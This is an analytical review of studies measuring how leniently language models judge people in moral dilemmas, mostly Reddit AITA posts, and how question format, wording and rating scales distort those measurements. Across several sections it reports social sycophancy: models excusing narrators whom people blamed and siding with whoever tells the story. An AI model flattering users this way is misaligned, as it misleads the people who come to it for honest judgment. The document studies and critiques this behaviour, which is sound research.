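*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ELEPHANT, a benchmark for how far models protect a user's self-image when the user may deserve criticism. One of its measures, moral endorsement, is the share of posts judged YTA on the forum that a model labels NTA. The researchers tested eight models on 2,000 posts whose top comment said YTA and 2,000 whose top comment said NTA. When the models could answer only YTA or NTA, they missed 44 percent of the YTA verdicts on average.

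The table adds *d*′ and *c*, calculated from the published error rates.

| Model | Cleared though the forum blamed | Blamed though the forum cleared | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52% | 5% | 1.59 | 0.85 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 56% | 13% | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65% | 21% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 14% | 1.23 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45% | 15% | 1.16 | 0.46 |
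| Llama 4 Scout | 34% | 38% | 0.72 | −0.05 |
| Mistral 7B | 37% | 44% | 0.48 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 47% | 0.99 | −0.42 |

Cheng and colleagues describe Gemini as an outlier that gives too many YTA verdicts. It gave that verdict to 65 percent of the narrators, compared with the forum's 50 percent. Mistral 7B and Llama 4 Scout also gave it to slightly more than half, so the finding that models give fewer YTA verdicts than people do holds for five of the eight models.

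Moral endorsement alone doesn't reliably show how reluctant a model is to blame the narrator. Llama 3 8B missed more YTA verdicts than GPT-4o, even though its criterion is lower, meaning it was less reluctant to blame. It missed so many largely because it could barely distinguish the narrators the forum blamed from the others. GPT-4o distinguished them best of the eight models and was also the most reluctant to blame.

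These results also depend on the balanced sample. If each model kept its error rates on posts with the forum's usual mix, only GPT-4o would still blame fewer narrators than people do, about 12 percent compared with 17 percent. GPT-4o became less reluctant to blame narrators when Cheng and colleagues added a request for direct advice, even if critical. Its criterion fell from 0.85 to 0.53, while its *d*′ barely changed, from 1.59 to 1.51.

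### Both sides of the same conflict

A later version of the benchmark includes a test that doesn't depend on how many narrators the forum blames. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) took 1,591 posts with the verdict NTA and used GPT-4o to retell each from the other party's viewpoint. A model whose values merely differed from the forum's should still side with the same person in both versions. On average, the 11 models answered NTA to both versions in 48 percent of the pairs. The rate was 15 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22 percent for GPT-5 and 68 percent for Llama 3 8B.

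Two NTA verdicts contradict each other only if NTA means that the other party is at fault. Since the models had to choose between YTA and NTA, a model that blamed neither party would also have answered NTA twice. The test therefore can't distinguish siding with whoever tells the story from consistently judging that nobody did wrong.

Retelling the stories in the third person changed the rate little. It fell from 40 to 35 percent for GPT-4o and rose from 67 to 68 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. If the models were simply flattering the user, the rate should have fallen considerably. The results suggest that these models tend to excuse the person whose side of the story they read, whether or not that person is the user.

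Some of the double NTA verdicts come from faulty retellings, since a retelling that leaves out the worst thing the narrator did may well deserve an NTA. Wang (2026) found in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* that 52 percent of the retold posts had lost important details. Using only the faithful retellings reduced the measured rate by 13 percentage points.

In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (November 2026), Klem and Peters repeated the test with newer models and 1,000 pairs. They queried each model through its API, the programming interface that researchers normally use, and through the chat interface that the public uses. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered NTA to both sides in 82.3 percent of pairs through the API, but in only 43.0 percent in the chat interface. ChatGPT-5.3's rate was 24.2 percentage points higher in the chat interface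 than through the API. Setting the API's temperature (the randomness of its answers) to zero did not change the results for the three models that allowed it. A finding about DeepSeek's leniency through the API therefore may not describe the product that most people use.

### Seven models with all five labels

Unlike these studies, *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) gave models the full list of forum verdicts, for 10,826 posts. Sachdeva and van Nuenen filtered the posts for quality but didn't select them by verdict, so each verdict's share is close to its usual share on the forum. The seven models are all from 2024 or earlier.

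| Judge | NTA | NAH | ESH | YTA | INFO | Narrator blame (YTA + ESH) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | 76.4% | about 2% | about 2% | 17% | about 2% | about 19% |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.3% | 0.5% | 10.5% | 31.3% | 2.4% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 6% | 5% | 12.7% | 0% | 17.7% |
| Claude Haiku | 86.9% | – | – | 8.3% | – | 8.3–13.1% |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 88.1% | – | – | 7.3% | – | 7.3–11.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1% | 15.1% | 5.1% | 79.2% | 0% | 84.3% |
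| Mistral 7B | 7.6% | 39.4% | 35.5% | 6.2% | 11.3% | 41.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 60.8% | 0% | 24.4% | 14.7% | 0% | 39.1% |

The paper gives GPT-4's NAH share as 0.06 percent and its ESH share as 0.05 percent, but with those figures GPT-4's shares add up to only 88 percent. The table uses 6 and 5 percent instead, on the assumption that the two figures are fractions. For Claude Haiku and PaLM 2, the paper gives only the NTA and YTA shares, so the table shows a range for narrator blame.

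Five of the seven models look more lenient than the forum when only YTA verdicts are counted. When ESH verdicts are added, Mistral and Gemma look harsher instead, blaming the narrator about twice as often as the forum does. GPT-4 blames the narrator about as often as the forum does.

We can also apply the earlier check for crossing cumulative shares if we leave out INFO and accept, for the sake of argument, the order NTA, NAH, ESH, YTA from mildest to harshest. Under every coding that gives harsher labels higher numbers, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are harsher than the forum, and Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 are more lenient. For GPT-4, Mistral and Gemma, the direction depends on the numbers chosen, so the study doesn't support a claim of either leniency or harshness.

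GPT-4 and the forum still often disagreed about individual posts. Sachdeva and van Nuenen compared the two sets of verdicts post by post and found an alpha of only 0.34, though this was the highest agreement of any model with the forum.

Newer models also vary widely. In the October 2026 study of gender by Sharma and colleagues, which kept only posts with at least 70 percent agreement on YTA or NTA, YTA made up 4 percent of verdicts from a distilled version of DeepSeek R1, 8 percent from Llama 3.1 70B, 18 percent from GPT-5 mini and 25 percent from Qwen-32B. Sharma and colleagues describe these baseline judgments as broadly lenient, though most forum users are lenient in that sense too. Among the large majority of posts where swapping genders didn't change Llama's verdict, the forum had blamed 17.4 percent of the narrators. GPT-5 mini probably blamed narrators about as often as the forum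 did, and Qwen-32B somewhat more often.

### Wrongness, fault and punishment

Other studies ask models to rate how wrong an act is, or to decide what should happen to someone. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave 21 models 116 short scenarios and asked them to rate how wrong each act was, from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"). Each scenario violates one kind of moral concern or, for comparison, only a social norm. In one, a boy laughs at an amputee (care), and in another, an employee jokes with competitors about the company's bad year (loyalty). The study compares the models' ratings with human ratings from a nationally representative American sample, published in 2015.

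On average, the models gave higher ratings than people to violations of care, fairness and liberty, and lower ratings to violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity. The difference was largest for loyalty. The same models would therefore look harsh on a test with mostly care scenarios and lenient on one with mostly loyalty scenarios.

The labels in this study have a clear order, but Kirgis reports averages and not the share of each rating, so readers can't check whether another coding would reverse a difference. The scoring can also make some models from OpenAI and xAI look more lenient than they are. Their score is the sum of the three most probable ratings, each multiplied by its probability. If those three probabilities add up to less than 1, the formula in effect counts the rest as 0, "not at all wrong". The effect is probably minor, and it can't explain why models gave higher ratings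 on care.

Models can also agree with people about responsibility but disagree about what follows from it. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 models in 19 configurations, some with extended reasoning. In their scenarios, two patients need the same kidney, and one has a history of heavy drinking, drug use, smoking or poor diet. When asked whether that patient was responsible for the behavior, the models averaged 4.43 on a five-point scale and people averaged 4.42.

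These averages are close to the top of the scale, so they leave little room for a difference to show. On other questions the models were milder. They rated the patient as much less at fault for not receiving the kidney than people did. Their ratings of responsibility and fault also fell sharply when the patient had no access to information about the risk, while people's ratings hardly changed. A study with more uninformed patients would therefore find the models more lenient.

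When people had to allocate the kidney, 67.6 percent gave it to the patient without the harmful habit. Models with reasoning turned on did so 9.4 percent of the time and the other models 24.7 percent, and most chose at random. The models also rated deciding by behavior as more unfair than people did (5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9). Choosing at random is lenient towards the patient with the habit, but it halves the other patient's chance of getting the kidney.

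In a game about unfair sharing, models were more punitive than people. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) had 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults watch one player divide 30 points with another, in splits ranging from even to 20 to 10. Each participant had 10 points and could pay between 0 and 9 of them to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. Four models each played the same game 1,017 times, each time with a prompt describing one of the human participants.

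All four models punished more often than people. Compared with people's odds of punishing, the odds were about 12 times as high for o3-mini, 35 times for GPT-3.5 and 45 times for DeepSeek R1. People punished more as the split became more unequal, whereas the models switched abruptly and hardly distinguished between a split of 16 to 14 and one of 20 to 10.

The game offers only two choices, so responses need no coding, but the choices themselves affect the comparison. Punishment always takes everything, so an observer cannot fine the divider just two points for a split of 16 to 14. People also give up real money when they punish, while a model loses nothing. The models were generally less sensitive to the cost, which may account for part of the gap. Comparing only the rounds where punishment was free would remove that difference. Asking participants to report their emotions also increased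 punishment, and the increase was larger for three of the four models than for people. The study therefore shows that these models enforced equal splits more often than people did under these rules, not that they are harsh in general.

Criminal cases provide another example of harshness. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) describes a prompting method that was highly accurate overall but severely biased towards guilty verdicts. A method can be both accurate and biased in this way when few of the defendants are innocent.

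### Could one leniency trait explain these results?

There is some evidence that certain models are consistently milder than others, whatever they judge, which is one thing a single trait could mean. Gemini was the model most ready to blame narrators in both Cheng and colleagues' first test and the study by Li and colleagues, although the two teams used different versions of Gemini and different posts. Kirgis found that models that gave milder ratings on loyalty also tended to give milder ratings on authority and sanctity, and that care ratings also correlated strongly with authority and sanctity ratings.

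The strongest evidence comes from *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies signal detection to yes-or-no questions about whether to act. Models that accepted more destructive actions also accepted more slight overshoots on other questions, with a rank correlation of 0.88 across 27 models. Each model seems to have one criterion, or threshold for accepting, that carries over between types of question. But these questions are not about blaming people, and the paper notes that the measured criterion also reflects a preference for one answer word. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) shows that such preferences affect moral verdicts most when a model is close to undecided.

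Even if some models are consistently more lenient than others, models in general may not be more lenient than people. One model could be more lenient than another on every topic while both were harsher than people about cruelty and more lenient about disloyalty. A leniency trait could explain the reported differences from people only if it shifted models' verdicts in the same direction across topics.

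The case for such a trait is that many models seem to avoid holding a particular person responsible. They clear narrators whom the forum blamed, assign less fault to patients, and reject a patient's habits as a basis for deciding who gets a kidney. Training may encourage this. Cheng and colleagues found that, in datasets used to train models on human preferences, the preferred responses to requests for advice were more validating and less direct than the rejected ones. A general tendency to spare people's feelings could produce mild verdicts without affecting ratings of abstract wrongdoing.

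The punishment game counts against this explanation, because there the models chose a severe penalty for a particular person. DeepSeek R1 was reluctant to blame narrators in the study by Li and colleagues (criterion about 0.30), but in the game it had the highest of the three odds ratios above. All nine models in the hate speech study described earlier called comments hateful more readily than the median human rater. Models also blamed narrators more often when the other party was a woman, whereas a uniform reluctance to blame would not depend on who that party was.

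Concern about harm and unequal treatment fits several of these results better. It would make models judge violations of care and fairness more harshly, readily punish unequal splits, and refuse to allocate a kidney based on behavior. It might also explain part of the gender effect, because Sharma and colleagues found that models rated harm to the other party 0.29 to 0.47 points higher on a ten-point scale when that person was a woman rather than a man in the same conflict. It doesn't explain why many models excuse narrators whom people blame, often for hurting someone. Li and colleagues tentatively attribute that to the weight models give to practical justifications.

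The studies used different models, cases and answer options, so they can't show which explanation is right. A researcher could give the same models and people all of these tasks to check whether the models that are milder than people in one task are also milder in the others.

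## How question format and use of the scale change the score

Evaluators who give every model the same moral cases must still decide how to word them. In one forum post that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used, the narrator questioned a girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of four models answered that no one was at fault. The researchers then replaced the closing question, which asked whether the narrator was the asshole, with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three of the four models now blamed the narrator alone. If wording often has this effect, a model's leniency score depends partly on how the question was worded.

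### Editing the story and the question

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 2,939 posts from early 2025 and had a language model write 11 edited versions of each. Three versions made surface edits, such as adding a remark about the weather. Two changed the point of view, either by removing the forum's jargon or by retelling the story in the third person. The other six added a persuasive cue, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted." GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B gave 129,156 verdicts on the edited versions. A verdict counted as a flip if it differed from the model's most common answer in three runs on the original post.

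In other versions of the question, the researchers had models explain before giving a verdict, moved the instructions to the system message (the part of a prompt that holds standing instructions), or removed the instructions and labels.

| Change | Verdicts that flipped | Range across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| None (same post, asked again) | 8.3% | 3.9–13.4% |
| Surface edit | 7.5% | 7.1–8.2% |
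| Persuasive cue | 10.8% | 10.0–12.1% |
| Changed point of view | 24.3% | 17.2–30.2% |
| Explanation before verdict | 22.8% | 13–30% |
| Instructions in the system message | 22.5% | 11–39% |
| No instructions or labels | 55.0% | 47–69% |

Surface edits changed verdicts no more often than asking the same question again. Changing the story's point of view had a much larger effect, but that change may not be the whole cause, because models judging those versions also received different instructions and label names. These included the loosely defined substitute for NTA that clears the narrator without blaming anyone else.

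Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that question format matters more than anything else they varied. But the last three rows of the table come from a different sample, with equal numbers of posts that GPT-4.1 had labeled YTA, NTA, ESH and NAH. Only a quarter of GPT-4.1's verdicts in this sample were NTA, compared with 55.6 percent of the models' verdicts on ordinary posts. NTA verdicts flipped least often under the edits, and NAH and ESH verdicts flipped most often, so the last three rows would probably be lower on ordinary posts. The table therefore doesn't establish that question format matters more than point of view.

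### When the labels disappear

In one format, the models saw only the text of the dilemma, without instructions or labels, and a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, sorted their replies into the forum's verdicts. In this format, 9.2 percent of replies blamed the narrator alone, compared with 38.2 percent in the standard format, and 21.0 percent gave no verdict. When the models explained first but still had to choose a label, only 0.2 percent of replies gave no verdict.

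Van Nuenen and Sachdeva infer that the format makes the models act as moral judges. That seems right, but we can't attribute the change to the labels alone, because the researchers removed the instruction to judge at the same time.

Missing verdicts cannot explain the whole fall. If we drop the replies without a verdict, the share that blamed the narrator alone is 9.2/79.0, or 11.6 percent. Even if all of those replies had blamed the narrator alone, the share would be 30.2 percent, still below 38.2. If the standard format had given 25 percent instead of 9.2, we couldn't tell whether the models had become milder or had only stopped giving verdicts.

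Sorting prose into labels also introduces errors. The two people who checked the sorting agreed with each other more on narrator blame than on the five labels. With five labels, GPT-4.1-mini matched each of them on only about half the replies. It also used the "no verdict" label too often, for 40 percent of the replies in the check, compared with 15 to 19 percent for people. Some of the 55 percent of flips are therefore probably sorting errors. Narrator blame is the safer measure for free-form replies because GPT-4.1-mini agreed with people much more on it.

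Many researchers discard missing verdicts. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated an experiment in which models choose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Following the original method, they excluded the 20 percent of replies in which Llama 2 7B did not clearly choose a case. Some of its later refusals explained that both cases involved people's deaths, which Oh and Demberg considered a good response in principle. A model that declines the hardest dilemmas will be scored only on the easier ones, so its score will cover a different set of cases from that of a model that answers them all.

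The names of the options affected the result too. When Oh and Demberg replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2's apparent moral preferences almost entirely reversed. With the letters, it nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer. The original experiment had also put some kinds of victims in the first case about three times as often as in the second, so a model that chose by position alone would have appeared to have moral preferences. Balancing the positions removed that artifact, but switching to letters still changed 53 percent of Llama 2's choices and 20 percent of those made by the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

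### The direction of the flips

A high flip rate need not change a model's average leniency, because flips in opposite directions can cancel. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva therefore calculated a net blame direction. Let *B* be the number of flips from clearing the narrator to blaming them, and *C* the number in the other direction. The index is

(*B* − *C*) / (*B* + *C*)

The index runs from −1, when every flip it counts clears the narrator, to +1, when every one blames the narrator. It measures how one-sided the flips are, but not how far they moved the score. Three flips toward blame and one toward clearing give (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5, and so do 300 toward blame and 100 toward clearing. If each set came from 1,000 verdicts, the first would raise the share of verdicts blaming the narrator by 0.2 percentage points and the second by 20.

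Across the three changes of question format, 1,715 verdicts flipped toward clearing the narrator and 395 toward blame, giving an index of −0.63. The difference of 1,320 flips, out of 14,400 comparisons, lowers narrator blame by about 9 percentage points. Edits to the story shifted verdicts the other way, with 5,426 flips toward blame and 3,283 toward clearing. The index for these edits is +0.25, but the difference is only 1.7 percentage points of all verdicts on edited posts.

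Van Nuenen and Sachdeva interpret the first result as a systematic bias toward clearing the narrator. But only a verdict that blames the narrator can flip toward clearing, and the balanced sample has unusually many blaming verdicts. Suppose half of the 14,400 starting verdicts blamed the narrator, as for GPT-4.1. Then 1,715 of 7,200 blaming verdicts flipped (23.8 percent), compared with 395 of 7,200 clearing verdicts (5.5 percent). The table applies these two rates to 1,000 verdicts with other starting mixes.

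| Starting verdicts that blame the narrator | Flips toward clearing | Flips toward blame | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 119 | 27 | 4.3 to 1 |
| 44% | 105 | 31 | 3.4 to 1 |
| 30% | 71 | 38 | 1.9 to 1 |
| 19% | 45 | 44 | about 1 to 1 |

Of the models' ordinary verdicts, 55.6 percent were NTA, so at most 44 percent blamed the narrator. In the earlier study of all five labels, the forum blamed the narrator about 19 percent of the time. If the models' rate were that low and the two flip rates stayed the same, the tilt would disappear.

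The mix of starting verdicts may also help explain why edits to the story moved more verdicts toward blame than away from it. Those edits used ordinary posts, where more verdicts clear the narrator and can flip toward blame. If fewer than 38 percent of the starting verdicts blamed the narrator, a blaming verdict was more likely to flip than a clearing one, even though fewer blaming verdicts flipped in total. Verdicts against the narrator would then be less stable in both experiments. That is a more limited finding than a bias toward clearing narrators, because its effect on the average score depends on the cases.

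### Bad smells, other opinions and the last word

Shaw and colleagues tested whether irrelevant context changes a model's verdict. They collected 60 pleasant, neutral or unpleasant distractors, half of them short texts and half images. One text described a picnic and another a foul smell. They placed the texts in the instructions for judging forum posts and everyday situations from the Norm Bank.

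On 250 forum posts, the distractors shifted the probability of a verdict by up to 28 percentage points on average, but in no consistent direction across models. On the Norm Bank's labels, unpleasant texts consistently made "wrong" more likely, by 48 points for Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. This model would look much harsher than people if a researcher tested it after a description of something unpleasant. Three of the four models were small, though, so newer and larger ones may be less sensitive.

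Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, found that four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, ignored small talk about the weather. The researchers simulated 48,000 conversations about 200 dilemmas in which a user gave one reason for an action and one against it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the four models tested, rated each model's final advice from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it").

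Swapping the order of the two reasons changed whether a model recommended the action in 13 to 22 percent of cases. Putting both reasons in one message instead of two changed the recommendation in 10 to 24 percent. When the reasons came in separate messages, the later one had more influence, so models would seem more cautious if the objection always came last than if it always came first. Using both orders equally often would balance this effect in the average, but individual verdicts would still depend on the order.

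A model's verdict can also change after it reads another model's answer. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had models debate the 1,000 forum posts on which commenters disagreed most. In one version, two models judged separately, read each other's answers and then judged again. GPT-4.1 revised its first verdict in 0.6 to 3.1 percent of these debates, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 28 to 41 percent.

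In the other version, the models took turns, so the second could read the first one's verdict before giving its own. Each verdict a model had just read multiplied its odds of choosing the same label by 9.2 for GPT-4.1, 5.2 for Gemini and 1.03 for Claude. GPT-4.1 therefore looks like the least likely of the three to change its verdict when the models answer at the same time, but the most influenced by another model's verdict when they take turns.

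### The right order at the wrong level

Some studies have a model rate cases on a numerical scale instead of using verdict labels. They often check the ratings by measuring how well they reproduce a human ranking. Lyu and Thompson (2026) show in *Right Order, Wrong Scale* why this check can't establish whether the model is harsh or lenient.

In a hypothetical example, a worker with paralegal experience rates five AI-written case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 on a nine-point scale, where 7 or more means acceptable. A language model acting as judge rates the same summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. It ranks them in the same order as the worker but accepts none, while the worker accepts three. A second judge that rated them 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 would also reproduce the ranking but accept one.

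Replacing every rating *x* with *ax* + *b*, where *a* is positive, doesn't change the ranking. By choosing *b*, we can give the new ratings any average within the scale's limits. The ranking therefore doesn't determine the average or the number of acceptable summaries. The same is true of moral verdicts. Two judges can rank five narrators identically from least to most blameworthy, while one gives YTA to the three most blameworthy and the other gives it to nobody.

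Lyu and Thompson found such differences in real ratings. They compared 33 judge configurations (each a combination of a model, its training and a prompt) with ratings by workers who reported experience in the relevant occupation. All 33 ranked the responses better than chance, but each one's average differed from the workers' by more than sampling error would explain. Twenty-nine were too harsh and four too generous. Workers rated 61.1 percent of the responses acceptable, while the configurations accepted between 3.0 and 97.9 percent.

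An average rating close to the workers' did not guarantee a similar acceptance rate. One configuration based on OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B averaged 0.12 points above the workers, but it accepted 78.4 percent of the responses. Its ratings were less spread out than the workers', and many fell close to the cutoff of 7.

The same model could also rate responses too high in one format and too low in another. One fine-tuned judge rated responses 1.21 points above the workers when given them one at a time, but 0.65 points below when given the responses to a task together, along with examples of rated responses. Lyu and Thompson found nearly the same reversal on a second set of tasks (+1.26 and −0.70). The second format also required fewer ratings of each response, so we don't know which change caused the reversal.

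These results concern the quality of work, so they don't show that the same models judge people harshly. The mathematical point about rankings still applies to moral verdicts, because it holds for any scale. A change of format might also reverse the direction of bias in moral verdicts, but a researcher would have to test this.

Lyu and Thompson used some of the workers' ratings to recalibrate the judges, which almost eliminated the difference in averages. That makes sense if the judge is supposed to stand in for workers and any difference is an error. In a moral evaluation, however, calibration would remove the difference from people that the researcher wants to measure.

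### Favorite numbers and the length of the scale

Models may also use only part of a scale. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) had models rate political texts from 1 to 9 on qualities such as how negative a campaign ad was. The ratings clustered around a few numbers, which differed between models. Llama 3.3 70B gave most ads either a 1 or an 8. If a model rated wrongdoing this way, a small change to one case could move its rating by seven points, while a larger change to another case might not move its rating at all.

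One remedy is to average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each. If P(*s*) is the probability of rating *s*, the score is

Σ *s* P(*s*) / Σ P(*s*)

Suppose a model gives the rating 1 a probability of 0.5 and the rating 8 a probability of 0.3, and the other 0.2 goes to text that isn't a rating. Its most likely rating is 1, but its weighted average is (0.5 + 2.4)/0.8 ≈ 3.6. Dividing by 0.8 keeps the other 0.2 from counting as a rating of zero, a problem with some of the scores in Kirgis's study. Licht and colleagues found that the weighted average matched human comparisons better than the most likely rating did, but the average still assumes equal steps between ratings.

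Another remedy is to show the model two texts and ask which is more extreme. This also improved on direct ratings, but comparisons can only place the texts relative to one another. If a model rates one narrator as worse than another, a researcher still doesn't know whether it would label either as at fault.

The length of the scale seems to matter less for moral questions than for some others. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had 12 graduate students and six models rate 150 items on scales from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The paper measures agreement with a coefficient that has a maximum of 1. Unlike a correlation, this coefficient falls when one side gives consistently higher ratings.

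| Scale | Agreement between people and models, all items | Agreement on the 25 moral items |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.891 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.843 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.857 |

On a larger set of moral items, the models' own ratings after rescaling had an average agreement of 0.96 between scales, compared with 0.74 for ratings of open-ended chatbot answers. People and models agreed most on the 0–5 scale overall, but with 25 moral items the differences in the last column may be due to chance. The coefficient also doesn't measure whether the models' ratings were above or below people's, so we can't tell from the study which scale makes a model look more lenient.

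### Comparing models in a fixed format

An evaluator can accept that question format and use of the scale change the score, and still argue that a test only needs to be the same for everyone. Schools keep using an exam even though students would have scored differently on another one. If two models, or two versions of one model, answer the same questions in the same format, the format can bias the comparison only if they respond to it differently.

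We can write the score of model *m* in format *f* as

*S*(*m*, *f*) = *L*(*m*) + *F*(*f*) + *I*(*m*, *f*)

Here *L* is the model's general leniency, *F* is the effect that the format has on every model, and *I* is any further effect it has on this model in particular. The difference between models A and B in one format is

*S*(A, *f*) − *S*(B, *f*) = *L*(A) − *L*(B) + *I*(A, *f*) − *I*(B, *f*)

The shared effect *F* cancels, however large it is. The comparison is sound if the difference between the two *I* terms is small.

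There is some evidence that models often keep their order when the format changes. In the study by Li and colleagues, the four models that agreed best with people kept the same order on all three scales, and the last two changed places only on the 0–100 scale. In the debates, a prompt that put more weight on reaching consensus made all three models revise their verdicts more often, but GPT-4.1 still revised least often. Before the debates began, GPT-4.1 had answered NTA to 79 to 85 percent of the posts and Gemini 2.0 Flash to 51 to 52 percent. Only a large difference in how the two models respond to the format could explain a gap of that size.

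GPT-4.1's two figures, 78.8 and 84.9 percent, come from the same 1,000 posts, both before it had seen another model's verdict. A gap as small as six points between two models in a single run could therefore mean very little.

The *I* terms can also be large. Moving the instructions to the system message flipped 39 percent of GPT-4.1's verdicts but only 11 percent of Claude's. Some of those flips may have canceled out, but testing one format isn't enough to tell. When the models took turns in the debates, GPT-4.1 went from the least to the most compliant of the three. New versions of a model can raise the same problem. If a developer trains a new version to follow labels more strictly, its score on a labeled test may change while its ordinary advice stays the same. Rasch estimates of rater severity from a single questionnaire have the same limit.

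The reply is weakest when models are compared with people. A forum commenter chooses an abbreviation after reading a post and perhaps other people's comments, while a model reads a prompt that defines five labels and specifies the form of the answer. Because these formats differ, *F* doesn't cancel. Even if a researcher gave people the model's exact prompt, the order of the labels or the request for an explanation might affect people and the model differently. With a fixed format, a researcher can therefore show that one version of a model blames narrators more often than another in that format, but not whether either is harsher than people.

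A researcher can test how much a result depends on format by repeating the comparison in several formats chosen in advance, such as different label names, both orders of the options, and free-form replies sorted by how much they blame the narrator. If the difference has the same sign in every format, no single format is responsible for it. If the sign changes, the researcher can report the result for each format, but averaging the results would require deciding how much weight to give each format.
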